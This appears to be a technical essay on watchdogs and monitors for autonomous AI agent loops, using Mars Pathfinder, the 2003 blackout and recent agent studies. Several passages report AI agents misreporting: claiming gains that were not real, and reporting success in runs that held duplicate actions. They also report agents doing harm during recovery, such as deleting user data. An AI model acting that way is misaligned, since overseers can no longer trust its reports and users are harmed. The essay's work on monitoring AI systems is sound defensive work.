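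When the outcome can be measured quickly and reliably, it is therefore best to measure it after every round, outside the agent's control. Often the measurement is slow and unreliable. Park and Choi's simulator returns results immediately and without noise, but real signups arrive over days and vary by chance.

Suppose 5 percent of visitors sign up, and a change raises this to 5.5 percent. If a loop shows each version to 1,000 different visitors and accepts the new version only if it gets more signups, it will reject this improvement about a third of the time. It will also accept a change that lowers the rate to 4.5 percent more than a quarter of the time. With 20,000 visitors per version, the chance of rejecting the improvement falls to about 1 percent, but the test takes twenty times as long. A loop with few visitors should make fewer and larger changes, or treat a small difference as inconclusive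 and keep collecting data.

Research agents already act on noise of this kind. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji et al., 2026) compared agents' verdicts on their experiments with the logged results. When agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, only 16 percent of the improvements they reported had beaten the run's best result so far. In chip design the share was 29 percent. Repeating the same training run changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. In the training task, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on a gain that was not real. Repeating a promising experiment before building on it would have taken more computing time, but it would have filtered out many of these false gains.

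When the outcome takes days or weeks, a watchdog needs an intermediate signal of progress and should act on it cautiously. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for long scientific projects that checks whether each turn has made a lasting change to the project's files or shared notes. If the agent repeats an identical turn without any lasting change, the system warns it after three repeats and stops the run after six. If the turns differ but leave no lasting change, the system only issues a notice every fifteen turns, because the agent may be reading or waiting for a long computation.

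In Park and Choi's field account, the website's operators linked an intermediate signal to the slow outcome. The agent had to begin each round by calculating how many days the real figures had been flat. Above a set limit, analysis alone no longer counted as success, and the agent had to release something that could attract users, or improve the product and have the result checked from an outside user's point of view, or refer a decision upward. Below the limit, it was free to explore. Park and Choi did not test this rule separately, but it avoids requiring a measurable gain from every round, which would also block maintenance and changes whose benefits appear only later.

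If nobody can observe the outcome, the loop should record it as unknown, because a lack of complaints doesn't show that the work succeeded. A person can then check a random sample of results in full. If they check 30 results and find no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10 percent (at 95 percent confidence), so a small sample reveals frequent failures but can miss occasional ones. Where possible, the designer can instead give someone affected by the work, like the telecom customers in Advani's data, a way to check it, or have the program get the same answer in two ways, as the informed AppWorld programs did.

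## Restart, hold or call a person: Mars Pathfinder, Wactorz and LoopSkill

Restarting the stopped process is usually the quickest response to an alarm, but it can hide the fault that caused the stop or repeat an action that has already taken effect. The watchdog can instead hold the loop where it is or call a person. The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft restarted its whole computer. Wactorz, a system for long-lived AI agents, restarts most crashed agents but leaves some to the user. LoopSkill, a coding loop, holds when it cannot determine what it has already done.

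### Mars Pathfinder: a reset when one task ran late

Pathfinder landed on July 4, 1997, and within days its computer began to reset itself. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, explained the cause that December in *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997). A single computer ran all the craft's programs, called tasks. Eight times a second, a distribution task handed out new data from the instruments, and a scheduling task then prepared the next exchange with them. Each checked that the other had finished its part of the cycle. If the distribution task was late, the scheduling task declared an error, which reset the computer.

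The operating system always ran the task with the highest priority among those that were ready. The distribution task ranked near the top and a weather task near the bottom, but both needed the same lock, which only one task can hold at a time. The resets happened as follows:

1. The weather task took the lock.
2. Before it could release the lock, several medium-priority tasks became ready, and the operating system ran them instead.
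3. The distribution task started, needed the lock and had to wait for the weather task.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running because they outranked the weather task, so it could not release the lock.
5. The scheduling task woke up, found the distribution task unfinished and triggered the reset.

This is called priority inversion because an urgent task ends up waiting for less urgent ones. Nothing had crashed, and each task was following its rules.

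A reset restarted all the hardware and software, cancelled the commands under way and delayed the rest of that day's activities until the next day. *Mars Rover Experience with Threads*, a widely forwarded summary of a conference talk, reports that each reset also lost data. Reeves, who was in a better position to know, says that the data already collected survived in memory. An Associated Press report from that July, printed in The Spokesman-Review as *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break*, supports him. It says that the second reset in just over three days interrupted the transmission of a panorama but that no data was lost.

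The controllers first responded by scheduling activities one after another. This probably made resets rarer, since the fault occurred only when the medium-priority tasks were busy, but it did not fix the cause. To find the cause, the engineers ran the same activities repeatedly in a laboratory. The flight software included a recorder that logged what each task did, and the scheduling task stopped the recorder when it detected this error. The recordings were too large to send from Mars, but the engineers could read those made in the laboratory. They reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours, or at most about half a million cycles, and the log made the priority inversion obvious.

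The fix was to turn on priority inheritance, a setting that the operating system's supplier had left off to save time. With it on, a task that holds a lock runs at the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock until it releases the lock. The weather task would then have run ahead of the medium-priority tasks and released the lock. The team tested the change and sent it to Mars. The craft stored two copies of its software, and according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the team always kept one in its original form so that it had a clean copy to start from.

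### Does a restart hide the fault?

In 2018 the *ACM Queue* columnist KV answered a reader whose job-control system froze when it had too little work. Management gave the bug low priority because dummy jobs prevented the freeze. KV replied that bugs like this tend to appear at the worst possible time. He also had doubts about the usual remedy, a watchdog that kills and restarts the stuck process. A restart is fairly safe if the work is *idempotent* (doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once). Otherwise, errors can spread through the system or silently corrupt its results, and the watchdog may do more harm than good.

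Pathfinder partly supports this objection. The engineers had seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it, and they gave it a lower priority than the landing software. They had not tested data rates as high as they later got on Mars. Reeves defends their decision: "We had our priorities right." They knew the craft would recover, because they had designed it to survive repeated resets, even during its descent through the atmosphere. The landing allowed no second attempt, so it was reasonable to work on that first.

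His defence depends on what a reset could damage. The craft could resend an interrupted panorama a day later with little harm, but an agent that pays invoices could pay one twice after a restart. Pathfinder's engineers also knew which task had missed its deadline, so they had a place to start looking after the reset. A watchdog that kills a session, as Gas Town's termination procedure does, should first save the log and the reason for the kill. It should also count its restarts and alert a person when they become frequent, even if every restart succeeds.

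KV adds that engineers usually guess the timeout. Pathfinder's engineers did not have to guess, because the distribution task had to finish within each eighth-of-a-second cycle. An agent's turn has no such deadline, so it is more important that an unnecessary restart does no harm.

### Wactorz: restarting one agent at a time

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis et al., 2026) describes a system for agents that have to run for months in homes, laboratories and factories. If a user asks for a lamp to light up when a camera detects a person, a language model writes a small program to do this, and Wactorz runs it as an agent. Kasnesis and colleagues expect such programs to crash because a model wrote them.

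Each agent sends a heartbeat every ten seconds. If one crashes, a supervisor restarts only that agent, which reloads its saved state while the others keep running. After repeated crashes, the supervisor waits longer before each restart, from minutes up to an hour. It keeps restarting the agent indefinitely, because outages in the agent's dependencies usually end, and a retired agent would stay down until somebody noticed. OpenClaw, by contrast, disables a recurring job after ten consecutive failures.

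In a hypothetical example, the first delay is one second and each further delay is twice as long, up to an hour. If a database that the agent needs is down for a whole day, the agent restarts 34 times. With a fixed delay of one second, it would restart about 86,400 times, which would be expensive if each start called a language model. However, the longer delays slow recovery. If the database returns after ten minutes, the agent next restarts about seven minutes later, and after a long outage the extra wait can reach an hour.

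Waiting helps only with some kinds of crash. Apache Pekko's *Supervision and Monitoring*, part of the manual for a software library with similar supervisors, lists three causes, which respond differently to a restart:

| Cause of the crash | Restart with the saved state | Restart with a clean state |
|---|---|---|
| A service the agent needs is down | Works once the service returns | Works once the service returns, but loses the agent's data |
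| The agent's state is damaged | Fails if the damage was saved | Works |
| The code is wrong | Fails whenever the same situation recurs | Fails whenever the same situation recurs |

Pekko recommends clearing the state unless the cause of the failure is known, because the state may be damaged. Wactorz keeps the saved state, which suits agents that collect data for months but can bring a fault back.

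To see how Wactorz handled an error, a user in its demonstration asked for an agent that counts the people a camera detects and divides by zero once the count reaches ten. A restart alone would probably not have helped, because the agent would have reloaded a count of ten and crashed at the next detection. After three errors in four seconds, Wactorz sent the code and the error message to a language model, which rewrote the program. The count continued with 10, 11 and 12.

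The user had asked for a program that divided by zero, and the new program no longer did. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge that "a repair restores liveness, not intent". A model could remove a necessary safety check in the same way, and the agent's heartbeats would look healthy afterwards. Kasnesis and colleagues demonstrated the repair in a single run and have not measured how often such repairs succeed.

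When an agent's Python code fails to compile, Wactorz reports the agent to the user instead of restarting it, because the same code would produce the same error every time.

### When an action may already have happened

Suppose a job has to tell a customer that an order has shipped. At 9:00 it sends a request to a mail service. The service sends the email, but its confirmation gets lost. The job keeps waiting, and at 9:05 a watchdog kills and restarts it. The stored state still lists the customer as not informed, so the job sends the request again and the customer receives two emails.

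A unique identifier for the action, called an idempotency key, prevents this. Before the first attempt, the job saves the key "order 512, shipping notice" to its stored state and attaches it to the request. After the restart, it reads the key and sends the same request again. The mail service finds the key in its records, sends no second email and returns the confirmation of the first. This works only if the mail service supports such keys and the job keeps the original one, because a new key after the restart would result in the customer receiving two emails again.

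The job could also check whether the email exists before it sends another, or hold and do nothing. The number of emails the customer receives depends on what happened to the first request:

| First request | Send again | Check, then send if missing | Send again with the same identifier | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never arrived | 2 attempts, 1 email | 1 email | 1 email | No email |
| Carried out, but the confirmation got lost | 2 emails | 1 email | 1 email | 1 email |
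| Delayed, and arrives after the restart | 2 emails | 2 emails | 1 email | 1 email |

Checking fails in the last case because the email does not exist yet when the job looks for it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no method based on checking alone can avoid this unless there is a known limit on the delay. Until the delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost. A job that eventually repeats lost requests will therefore also repeat a delayed one if the delay is long enough. A watchdog has the same difficulty telling a slow process from a dead one.

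Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services. When only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they usually checked first. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56 percent. If the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking raised the share of tasks completed without a duplicate to 99 percent. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, the share was only 84 percent even with a one-hour wait, and the average task took about 50 minutes. With identifiers that the software attached automatically, the share was 94 percent and the average task took a minute and a half.

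Calling a person helped when agents could not check at all. The strongest models then asked a simulated operator 87 percent of the time and duplicated 13 percent of actions. When they could check, they duplicated about 30 percent, because they trusted checks that could not detect a delayed request. Li's simulated operator could look up what had actually happened and answered after 15 simulated minutes, so a real operator would probably help less. Without such a call, a person might never learn of a duplicate, since agents reported success in 90 percent of the runs that contained one.

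Failures in ordinary agent runs are messier than Li's. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs in AppWorld, the collection of simulated apps, in which an agent's code had failed after some of its actions had taken effect. They estimate that 24.6 percent of the agents' attempts to continue did harm that remained at the end, with a 95 percent interval of 15.6 to 34.4 percent. Two thirds of the harmful attempts repeated an action. The others deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, which an identifier does little to prevent.

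Trofimov and Novikov also tried letting a small model supply the identifiers. In 17 cases, this did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same action a new identifier when it rewrote its code. Li's agents usually kept the same identifier for the same action, but they were mostly stronger models. It is safer for the loop's own software to create and store the identifier.

The software should derive the identifier from the item of work and the step, like "order 512, shipping notice", and not only from the request's contents. This distinguishes a retry from a second action that the task requires. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that an identifier based only on the request's contents would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, but would also have matched necessary actions in 30 runs, for example when an agent had emptied a shopping cart and had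 to add the same product again.

### LoopSkill: holding until the record is clear

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding loop in which a controller agent assigns tasks to a worker agent and a reviewer agent checks the results. Only one program, the gateway, can change the official record of the loop's state. Before the controller sends an assignment, the gateway stores an entry identifying its recipient and content.

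If the confirmation gets lost, the controller goes back to this entry instead of creating a new one, and looks for a matching task. If exactly one task matches, the controller continues with it. If the outcome is still unclear after a limited number of attempts, LoopSkill pauses the timed wake-ups and keeps the entry marked as blocked. If the worker has finished but its reply gets lost, the gateway retrieves the stored report so that the worker does not repeat the work. LoopSkill also requires confirmation that the wake-ups are paused before it marks a project as finished, because the next wake-up could otherwise restart work.

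Zhao and colleagues gave three setups 30 minutes for each of 20 programming problems. Two attempts could not be scored:

| Setup | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| A worker and a reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

None of the 19 scored LoopSkill runs reached its official end, including the seven that had solved their problem. The study is weak evidence about LoopSkill's effect on problem solving, because Zhao and colleagues shortened it after seeing interim results and call it exploratory. On the 18 problems where both setups had valid results, the worker and reviewer solved every problem LoopSkill did and four more, but chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.125).

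Holding accounted for only three of the 19 runs that failed to finish. In those three, LoopSkill could not settle the outcome of an assignment. Six others failed while setting up the loop or identifying its tasks, eight failed because a report did not match the required format or the exact version of the code, and two broke other rules. Most of the failures therefore came from asking language models to copy long identifiers and fill in strict forms. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving this to ordinary code, which would keep the checks but make them easier to pass.

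The study measured the drawbacks of LoopSkill's caution much better than its benefits. Zhao and colleagues did not count how many duplicate actions the holds prevented, or how often the gateway accepted something it should have rejected. Holding is easiest to justify when repeating an action would be harmful and the service accepts no identifiers. A coding task that runs in a separate copy of the files can usually start again from the beginning.

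### Announcing a pause

A loop that holds on purpose goes silent, and an outside watchdog cannot tell this from a crash. Take again the loop with ten-minute heartbeats, five-minute checks and a 30-minute threshold. It sends a heartbeat at 12:00 and then pauses because it does not know whether a payment went through. What the watchdog does next depends on what it knows about the pause:

| What the watchdog knows | A person resumes the loop at 13:30 | Everyone forgets the pause |
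|---|---|---|
| Nothing | False alarm by 12:35 | Alarm by 12:35 |
| The loop is paused, with no end time | No alarm | No alarm, ever |
| The loop is paused until 14:00 | No alarm | Alarm by 14:35 |

If the watchdog restarts the loop automatically, an unannounced pause can do more harm than a false alarm, because the restarted loop may repeat a payment. Announcing the pause without an end time avoids this, but the pause can become permanent. It also hides a real crash, since a loop that crashes during the pause sends no heartbeats either.

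If the pause has an expiry time, the watchdog ignores the silence until 14:00 and then starts a new 30-minute countdown. The watchdog has to store the expiry time itself, because a loop that crashes during the pause cannot end it. When the pause expires, the watchdog should call a person rather than restart the loop, because the end of the pause does not show whether the payment went through. The announcement should therefore include the reason for the pause.

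A long pause also delays the detection of real faults. The crash at 12:05 would go unnoticed until at least 14:30. A series of 30-minute pauses would shorten the delay if whoever extends the pause checks the loop first. If a program extends the pause automatically, it can again last forever.

Wactorz increases the delay between restarts. An agent waiting an hour for its next restart sends no heartbeats, so the supervisor should send any outside watchdog the time of the next attempt. Wactorz agents can also ask the operator a question and wait for the answer, even across restarts. An inbox lists the open questions, but an agent whose question has no deadline may wait indefinitely if nobody opens it.

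## How a chain of monitors can end

Every watchdog can itself stop, so each one seems to need another to watch it. Written out as an argument, this monitor regress has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any monitor can stop without raising an alarm.
2. A monitor is useful only if somebody is certain to learn of such a stop.
3. Only another useful monitor can provide that certainty.
4. Therefore every useful monitor needs another above it, and the chain never ends.

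Premise 1 is true, as the silent failures at Dead Man's Snitch and Healthchecks.io showed. Premise 3 is doubtful, because a person or a test can also reveal that a monitor has stopped. But the argument already fails at premise 2, because a useful monitor only has to be likely, not certain, to work when the loop has stopped. If a loop stops 100 times and an unwatched watchdog reports 99 of the stops, the owner is much better off than with no watchdog.

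That condition is stricter than general reliability. Suppose a watchdog works 99 percent of the time, but one stop in ten comes from a network failure that also silences the watchdog. It misses all of those stops and 1 percent of the others, or 10.9 percent of all stops. A watchdog on a separate network that works only 95 percent of the time, with failures unrelated to the loop's, misses 5 percent, so it is better for this loop despite being less reliable overall.

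### Can a system diagnose itself?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, applies a version of the regress to a different question, whether norms can govern systems such as language models. Sarma argues that any physical system needs a monitor to halt it in time, because it will eventually malfunction under load. If that monitor must compute a judgement such as "my processing is compromised", it relies on the same capacity that may have failed. Confirming that the monitor still works would take a second monitor, and confirming that the second works would take a third.

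Sarma proposes ending the chain with an interrupt that halts the system without reasoning about the fault, much as pain makes a hand withdraw from a hot stove. Sarma compares this to a hardware watchdog timer, which resets a hung computer from outside its software.

The argument gives a good reason to distrust a system's report about its own health, but it assumes that the monitor and the system share computing capacity. Separating the monitor from the system matters more here than keeping reasoning out of the monitor. A monitor on another machine can do any amount of reasoning without depending on the machine it watches, while a simple timer fails if it loses the power supply it shares with the system. Even within one computer, a timer on one thread can detect that another thread has hung.

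Sarma also assumes premise 2, that somebody has to verify the monitor. A hardware timer would not meet that standard either, since it can break or a programmer can forget to switch it on. It is still a good place to end the chain because it has few parts and most software faults don't affect it.

### Eighty-eight minutes without an alarm

On August 14, 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio left 50 million people without electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Almost two hours before the failure spread, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had stalled. The final report of the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, gives this sequence:

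| Time | What happened | Who at FirstEnergy learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software stalls soon afterwards | Apparently nobody |
| 14:20 | Remote terminals begin to fail | Technicians, by automatic page |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over | Technicians, by automatic page |
| 14:54 | The backup fails | Technicians, by automatic page |
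| 15:05 | The first of three major power lines fails | Nobody |
| 15:08 | Technicians finish restarting the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | Nobody |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines fail | Nobody at once |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the technicians that "nothing seems to be updating" | Technicians and at least one operator |

(One operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote the entry then or later.)

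The alarm software had stalled while processing one alarm, and new data accumulated until it overflowed the memory buffer. The rest of the control system still collected correct measurements. Operators could have checked these by hand, but they didn't because they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was stable. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP phoned about a line that had briefly failed. It phoned again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment. FirstEnergy's operator saw no problem and answered that there had been no alarms.

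FirstEnergy had monitors above the alarm software, and they worked. They paged technicians when terminals and servers failed, and the technicians began repairing the servers. After the restart, automatic diagnostics confirmed that all the expected processes were running, including the alarm software, which was producing no alarms. The technicians did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving.

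Another monitor checking the pages would have found nothing wrong with them. Nothing checked whether the alarm software could still deliver an alarm. The Task Force notes that an alarm system can be set up to announce its own failure, but FirstEnergy's was not. With a test alarm due every ten minutes, one would have been overdue by about 14:25. A single test alarm after the restart at 15:08 would also have revealed the fault.

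The backup server took over the alarm software in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. When the servers failed, the pens on the control room's paper wall charts stayed at their last valid values and drew straight lines, but the investigators found no sign that anybody noticed.

The Midwest ISO (MISO), an outside organization, oversaw the reliability of FirstEnergy's grid. One of its main tools was a program that estimated the state of the network every five minutes. At about 12:15, the program gave a poor result because of outdated information about one line. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to find the fault and corrected it, but forgot to switch the runs back on and went to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but by then the program lacked the status of another failed line. The program did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04, two minutes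 before the blackout began to spread.

FirstEnergy's alarms and MISO's program failed for unrelated reasons. They were down together for 110 minutes because each fault lasted so long. Independent monitors are more likely to be down at the same time when repairs are slow.

Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. According to the Task Force's simulations, cutting off enough customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have saved the line whose failure set off the wider collapse. But FirstEnergy's operators had little training for such an emergency and might not have acted in time. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the organization that sets reliability rules for the North American grid, does not count the alarm failure as a cause and attributes the blackout to people's decisions and failures to act. That is fair to the extent that FirstEnergy's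 managers could have prepared for the alarm failure, since the software had failed before.

A later standard, NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)*, requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm software fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that this monitor may be part of the same control system, as long as it does not fail at the same moment as the alarm software. An earlier draft of the standard called for an "independent" monitor, but NERC removed the word for clarity.

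Even a monitor on FirstEnergy's main server could have warned somebody in the 27 minutes between the stall and the server's failure. A monitor on a separate machine would have had longer. The standard accepts system specifications as evidence that the monitor exists, so an operator may be able to comply without ever testing it.

### What a third monitor adds

Suppose each monitor watching a loop has a 0.01 probability of being down when the loop stops. If the monitors fail independently, the probability that all of them are down is 0.01², or 0.0001, with two monitors and 0.000001 with three.

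Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's failures have a common cause that disables all of them. The common cause then occurs with probability 0.001, which leaves each monitor a probability of 0.009 of failing on its own. For two and three monitors, the probability that all are down is approximately

*P*₂ = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

*P*₃ = 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.00100.

The difference is easier to see in the number of stops that go unreported:

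| Number of monitors | Missed in 10,000 stops, all failures independent | Missed in 10,000 stops, a tenth with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10.0 |

When the monitors share a common cause of failure, the second prevents about 89 misses per 10,000 stops and the third prevents fewer than one. A third monitor of a different kind, unaffected by that cause, would reduce the misses from 10.8 to about 0.1. It would be the better addition even if it were far less reliable than the others. If it were down a tenth of the time, the three monitors would miss about one stop in 10,000, compared with ten for three similar monitors.

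The result depends on the share of failures that have a common cause. If it were only 1 percent, adding the third similar monitor would roughly halve the missed stops, from about 2 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that a common cause always disables every monitor. In practice it may disable two and leave the third working, which makes a third monitor more useful than calculated here.

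The tenth is an invented figure, but common causes are a serious problem in nuclear power plants, where engineers have studied them for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concludes from operating experience that common causes contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems, because they can defeat the systems' redundancy. The NRC also warns in a separate report that uncertainties in the models can sometimes lead to an overestimate of the risk. Components that share a design, a location or a maintenance crew can fail together. Monitors of AI loops could do the same if they share a model provider, a cloud account or a settings file.

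### A very simple hardware timer

What a hardware watchdog timer proves about the software depends on where the signal that restarts its countdown comes from.

Suppose a controller runs three tasks and has a timer that resets the computer if a one-second countdown runs out. A programmer might restart the countdown from an interrupt, a hardware signal that makes the processor briefly leave its current work and run a short routine. If the interrupt occurs ten times a second, the routine keeps restarting the countdown even when one task is caught in an endless loop. The timer then never resets the computer, because the restarts show only that the processor can respond to interrupts.

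A better design makes every task report before the countdown restarts:

1. Each task sets its own flag when it completes a step.
2. A checking routine looks at all three flags.
3. If all are set, the routine clears them and restarts the countdown.
4. If any flag is missing, the routine does nothing, and the timer resets the computer once the second is up.

Clearing the flags is essential, because otherwise a task that worked once would count as healthy forever. The checking routine can also fail, restarting the countdown repeatedly without checking the flags. Some timers therefore accept a restart signal only within a set time window and treat an early one as a fault.

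In an autonomous loop, the scheduler, dispatcher, agent and scorer could each report this way. A dispatcher that checks the queue and finds it empty should still report, since it has worked correctly. But hardware countdowns typically last from a few milliseconds to about a minute, and an agent's turn can last much longer. So a small program would have to keep a longer deadline for each part and stop restarting the hardware timer when any part misses its deadline.

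The timer is a weak final monitor because it can restart a machine but cannot alert anyone when restarting doesn't fix the problem. FirstEnergy's technicians restarted the main server, but the alarms stayed frozen. The utility and its supplier later concluded that only a full restart of the control system would have fixed them. A timer also does nothing when the machine has no power. It is best used to keep the machine's own watchdog program running, with something else to raise the alarm if restarts don't work.

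### A receiver that shares no infrastructure

A dead man's switch on somebody else's servers handles faults that a hardware timer can't handle, such as a power cut or a lost connection. But it is hard to make sure that the receiver shares nothing with the loop. Stapelberg's receiver, for example, looks for the daily test email in Gmail and also sends its warning through Gmail, so it can do neither if Gmail fails. Stapelberg also suggests a filter that keeps the test emails out of the inbox, which avoids clutter but makes a person unlikely to notice if the emails stop.

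These shared parts are easy to overlook because they are often at the far end of the route, where the alarm has to reach a person. Two receivers from different companies may both send their alarms through the same paging service or to the same phone. A designer can find shared parts by tracing the whole route for each fault, from the loop to the person, and marking every component that the fault would disable.

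An outside receiver can also stop, as Dead Man's Snitch did. That usually only delays the alarm, but if a stopped loop recovers before the receiver does, the loop's owner may never learn that it stopped.

### Monitors that watch one another

Monitors can form a circle, although premise 3 of the regress assumes that they form a line, with each one watched from above. If monitor A watches both the loop and monitor B, and B watches A, every part has a watcher and no infinite chain is needed. Gas Town's Witnesses and Deacon work this way.

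But if A and B stop together, nobody outside the circle learns of it. With the figures above, that happens about 11 times as often as it would if their failures were independent. The connection between A and B can also break. Each monitor then stops receiving the other's messages and may falsely report that the other has failed. The harm is greater if each can also start a replacement for the other, because two copies of the same loop may then run at once and repeat each other's actions.

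The 2003 blackout shows another way for mutual watching to fail. Neighbouring utilities could see parts of each other's grids, and AEP noticed that something was wrong at FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy's operators trusted their own alarms, which were silent, over two phone calls. For mutual watching to work, an outside warning has to trigger a test of the monitor it contradicts, not just a second look at the same screen. A test alarm when AEP called at 14:32 would have shown that the alarm system had failed, more than an hour before FirstEnergy's staff understood what had happened.

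### A person who expects a regular message

A loop can send its owner a short message every morning, and the owner can investigate if none arrives. This needs almost no extra software, and the owner already has a reason to care whether the loop is running.

People are bad at noticing that something hasn't happened, especially after everything has worked for a long time. Someone who has received a daily message for three years has had more than 1,000 chances to learn that it isn't worth checking. Sarma cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey on this "automation complacency", in which operators monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable. The GitLab engineer took several days to notice that a Slack channel was unusually quiet.

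Better messages can reduce the problem. A program can keep sending "All is well" after the loop has stopped, just as FirstEnergy's charts kept drawing the last valid value. A message such as "138 rounds since yesterday, 12 changes accepted" contains numbers that should vary, so an unchanged total is a warning. Putting the message into something the reader needs is also safer. A team that opens the loop's results at a meeting every morning will notice within a day if there are none.

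Software can also request confirmation of each message from the reader and call a colleague if none comes. This covers the reader's holidays and illness, but it puts a program back at the end of the chain. The colleague would need to know that the program exists and what it means when no call comes.

### Stopping the loop on purpose

The most direct way to test whether a stopped loop would set off an alarm is to stop it. For example, an operator could suspend the loop that sends a heartbeat every ten minutes and has a 30-minute threshold and five-minute checks. If the operator does this immediately after the 12:00 heartbeat, the alarm should sound between 12:30 and 12:35. If it sounds earlier, the threshold is wrong. If no alarm has reached the person on duty by 12:35, some part of the route is broken, and the operator has learned this without a real failure.

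Such tests are important because a monitor's faults can stay hidden for as long as the loop works. Suppose a monitor breaks without warning once in 1,000 days on average, at a constant rate, and nobody checks it. The probability that it is broken is about 31 percent after one year and 67 percent after three. If the operator tests it every 20 days and repairs it at once, a fault lasts ten days on average, so the monitor is broken about 1 percent of the time, which is the 0.01 used in the calculation above. Suspending the loop for 35 minutes every 20 days takes about 0.1 percent of its running time.

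The regress argument is therefore partly right. A monitor won't stay reliable for years if nobody ever checks it, but an occasional test is enough, and the test doesn't need another monitor that runs all the time.

A test can also cause the failure it is meant to detect. MISO's analyst switched off an automatic process for a good reason and forgot to switch it back on. An operator could likewise forget to end the suspension after a stop test, and everyone who received the alarm would attribute it to the test. The suspension should therefore end automatically at a set time, and the operator should wait for the next heartbeat before closing the test.

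Each test also covers only one kind of stop. Suspending a process leaves the network, the disk and the power supply working, so this test cannot show whether the alarm would reach the operator if one of them failed. An operator can rotate the tests, for instance by suspending the agent one month and disconnecting the machine the next. Testing a spare loop avoids interrupting useful work, but it proves little about the real loop if the two have separate alarm settings.

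A scheduled test can also fail to run, and a missed test raises no alarm. If a program runs the tests, the person on duty should know the date and expect the alarm. That person then has to check for one expected event a month instead of one a day, and the test is unusual enough to remember.

### Choosing between the endings

The five endings fail under different conditions. The table assumes that the two mutual monitors run on separate machines at the same site and that the person reads the daily message:

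| Fault | Hardware timer | Outside receiver | Mutual monitors | Person with a daily message | Monthly stop test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hangs | Resets the machine if the agent has to report | Alarm | Alarm | Notices within about a day | Not designed for this |
| One machine loses power | Nothing | Alarm | Alarm from the other machine | Notices within about a day | Not designed for this |
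| The whole site loses its network | Nothing | Alarm | The alarm cannot leave the site | Notices within about a day | Not designed for this |
| Alarms go to an address nobody reads | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Notices only if the message uses the same address | Reveals the fault at the next test |

For most autonomous loops, the best starting point is an outside heartbeat receiver combined with a regular test in which someone stops the loop on purpose. The receiver reports an ordinary stop within minutes, and the test reveals a broken alert address that would keep the receiver's alarm from reaching anyone. The test isn't enough alone, because a loop that stops the day after a monthly test could stay down for a month.

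What to add next depends on how serious a missed stop would be. A hardware timer is worth adding when the machine is hard to reach and a reset cannot repeat a harmful action. If people use the loop's output every day, they already act as a slow monitor by complaining, and a message with the day's figures would help them notice a stop sooner. Mutual monitors are most useful in large installations that already have several sites. A second receiver with the same cloud provider and paging service would be the easiest addition, but judging by the arithmetic, it would probably prevent very few of the remaining misses.
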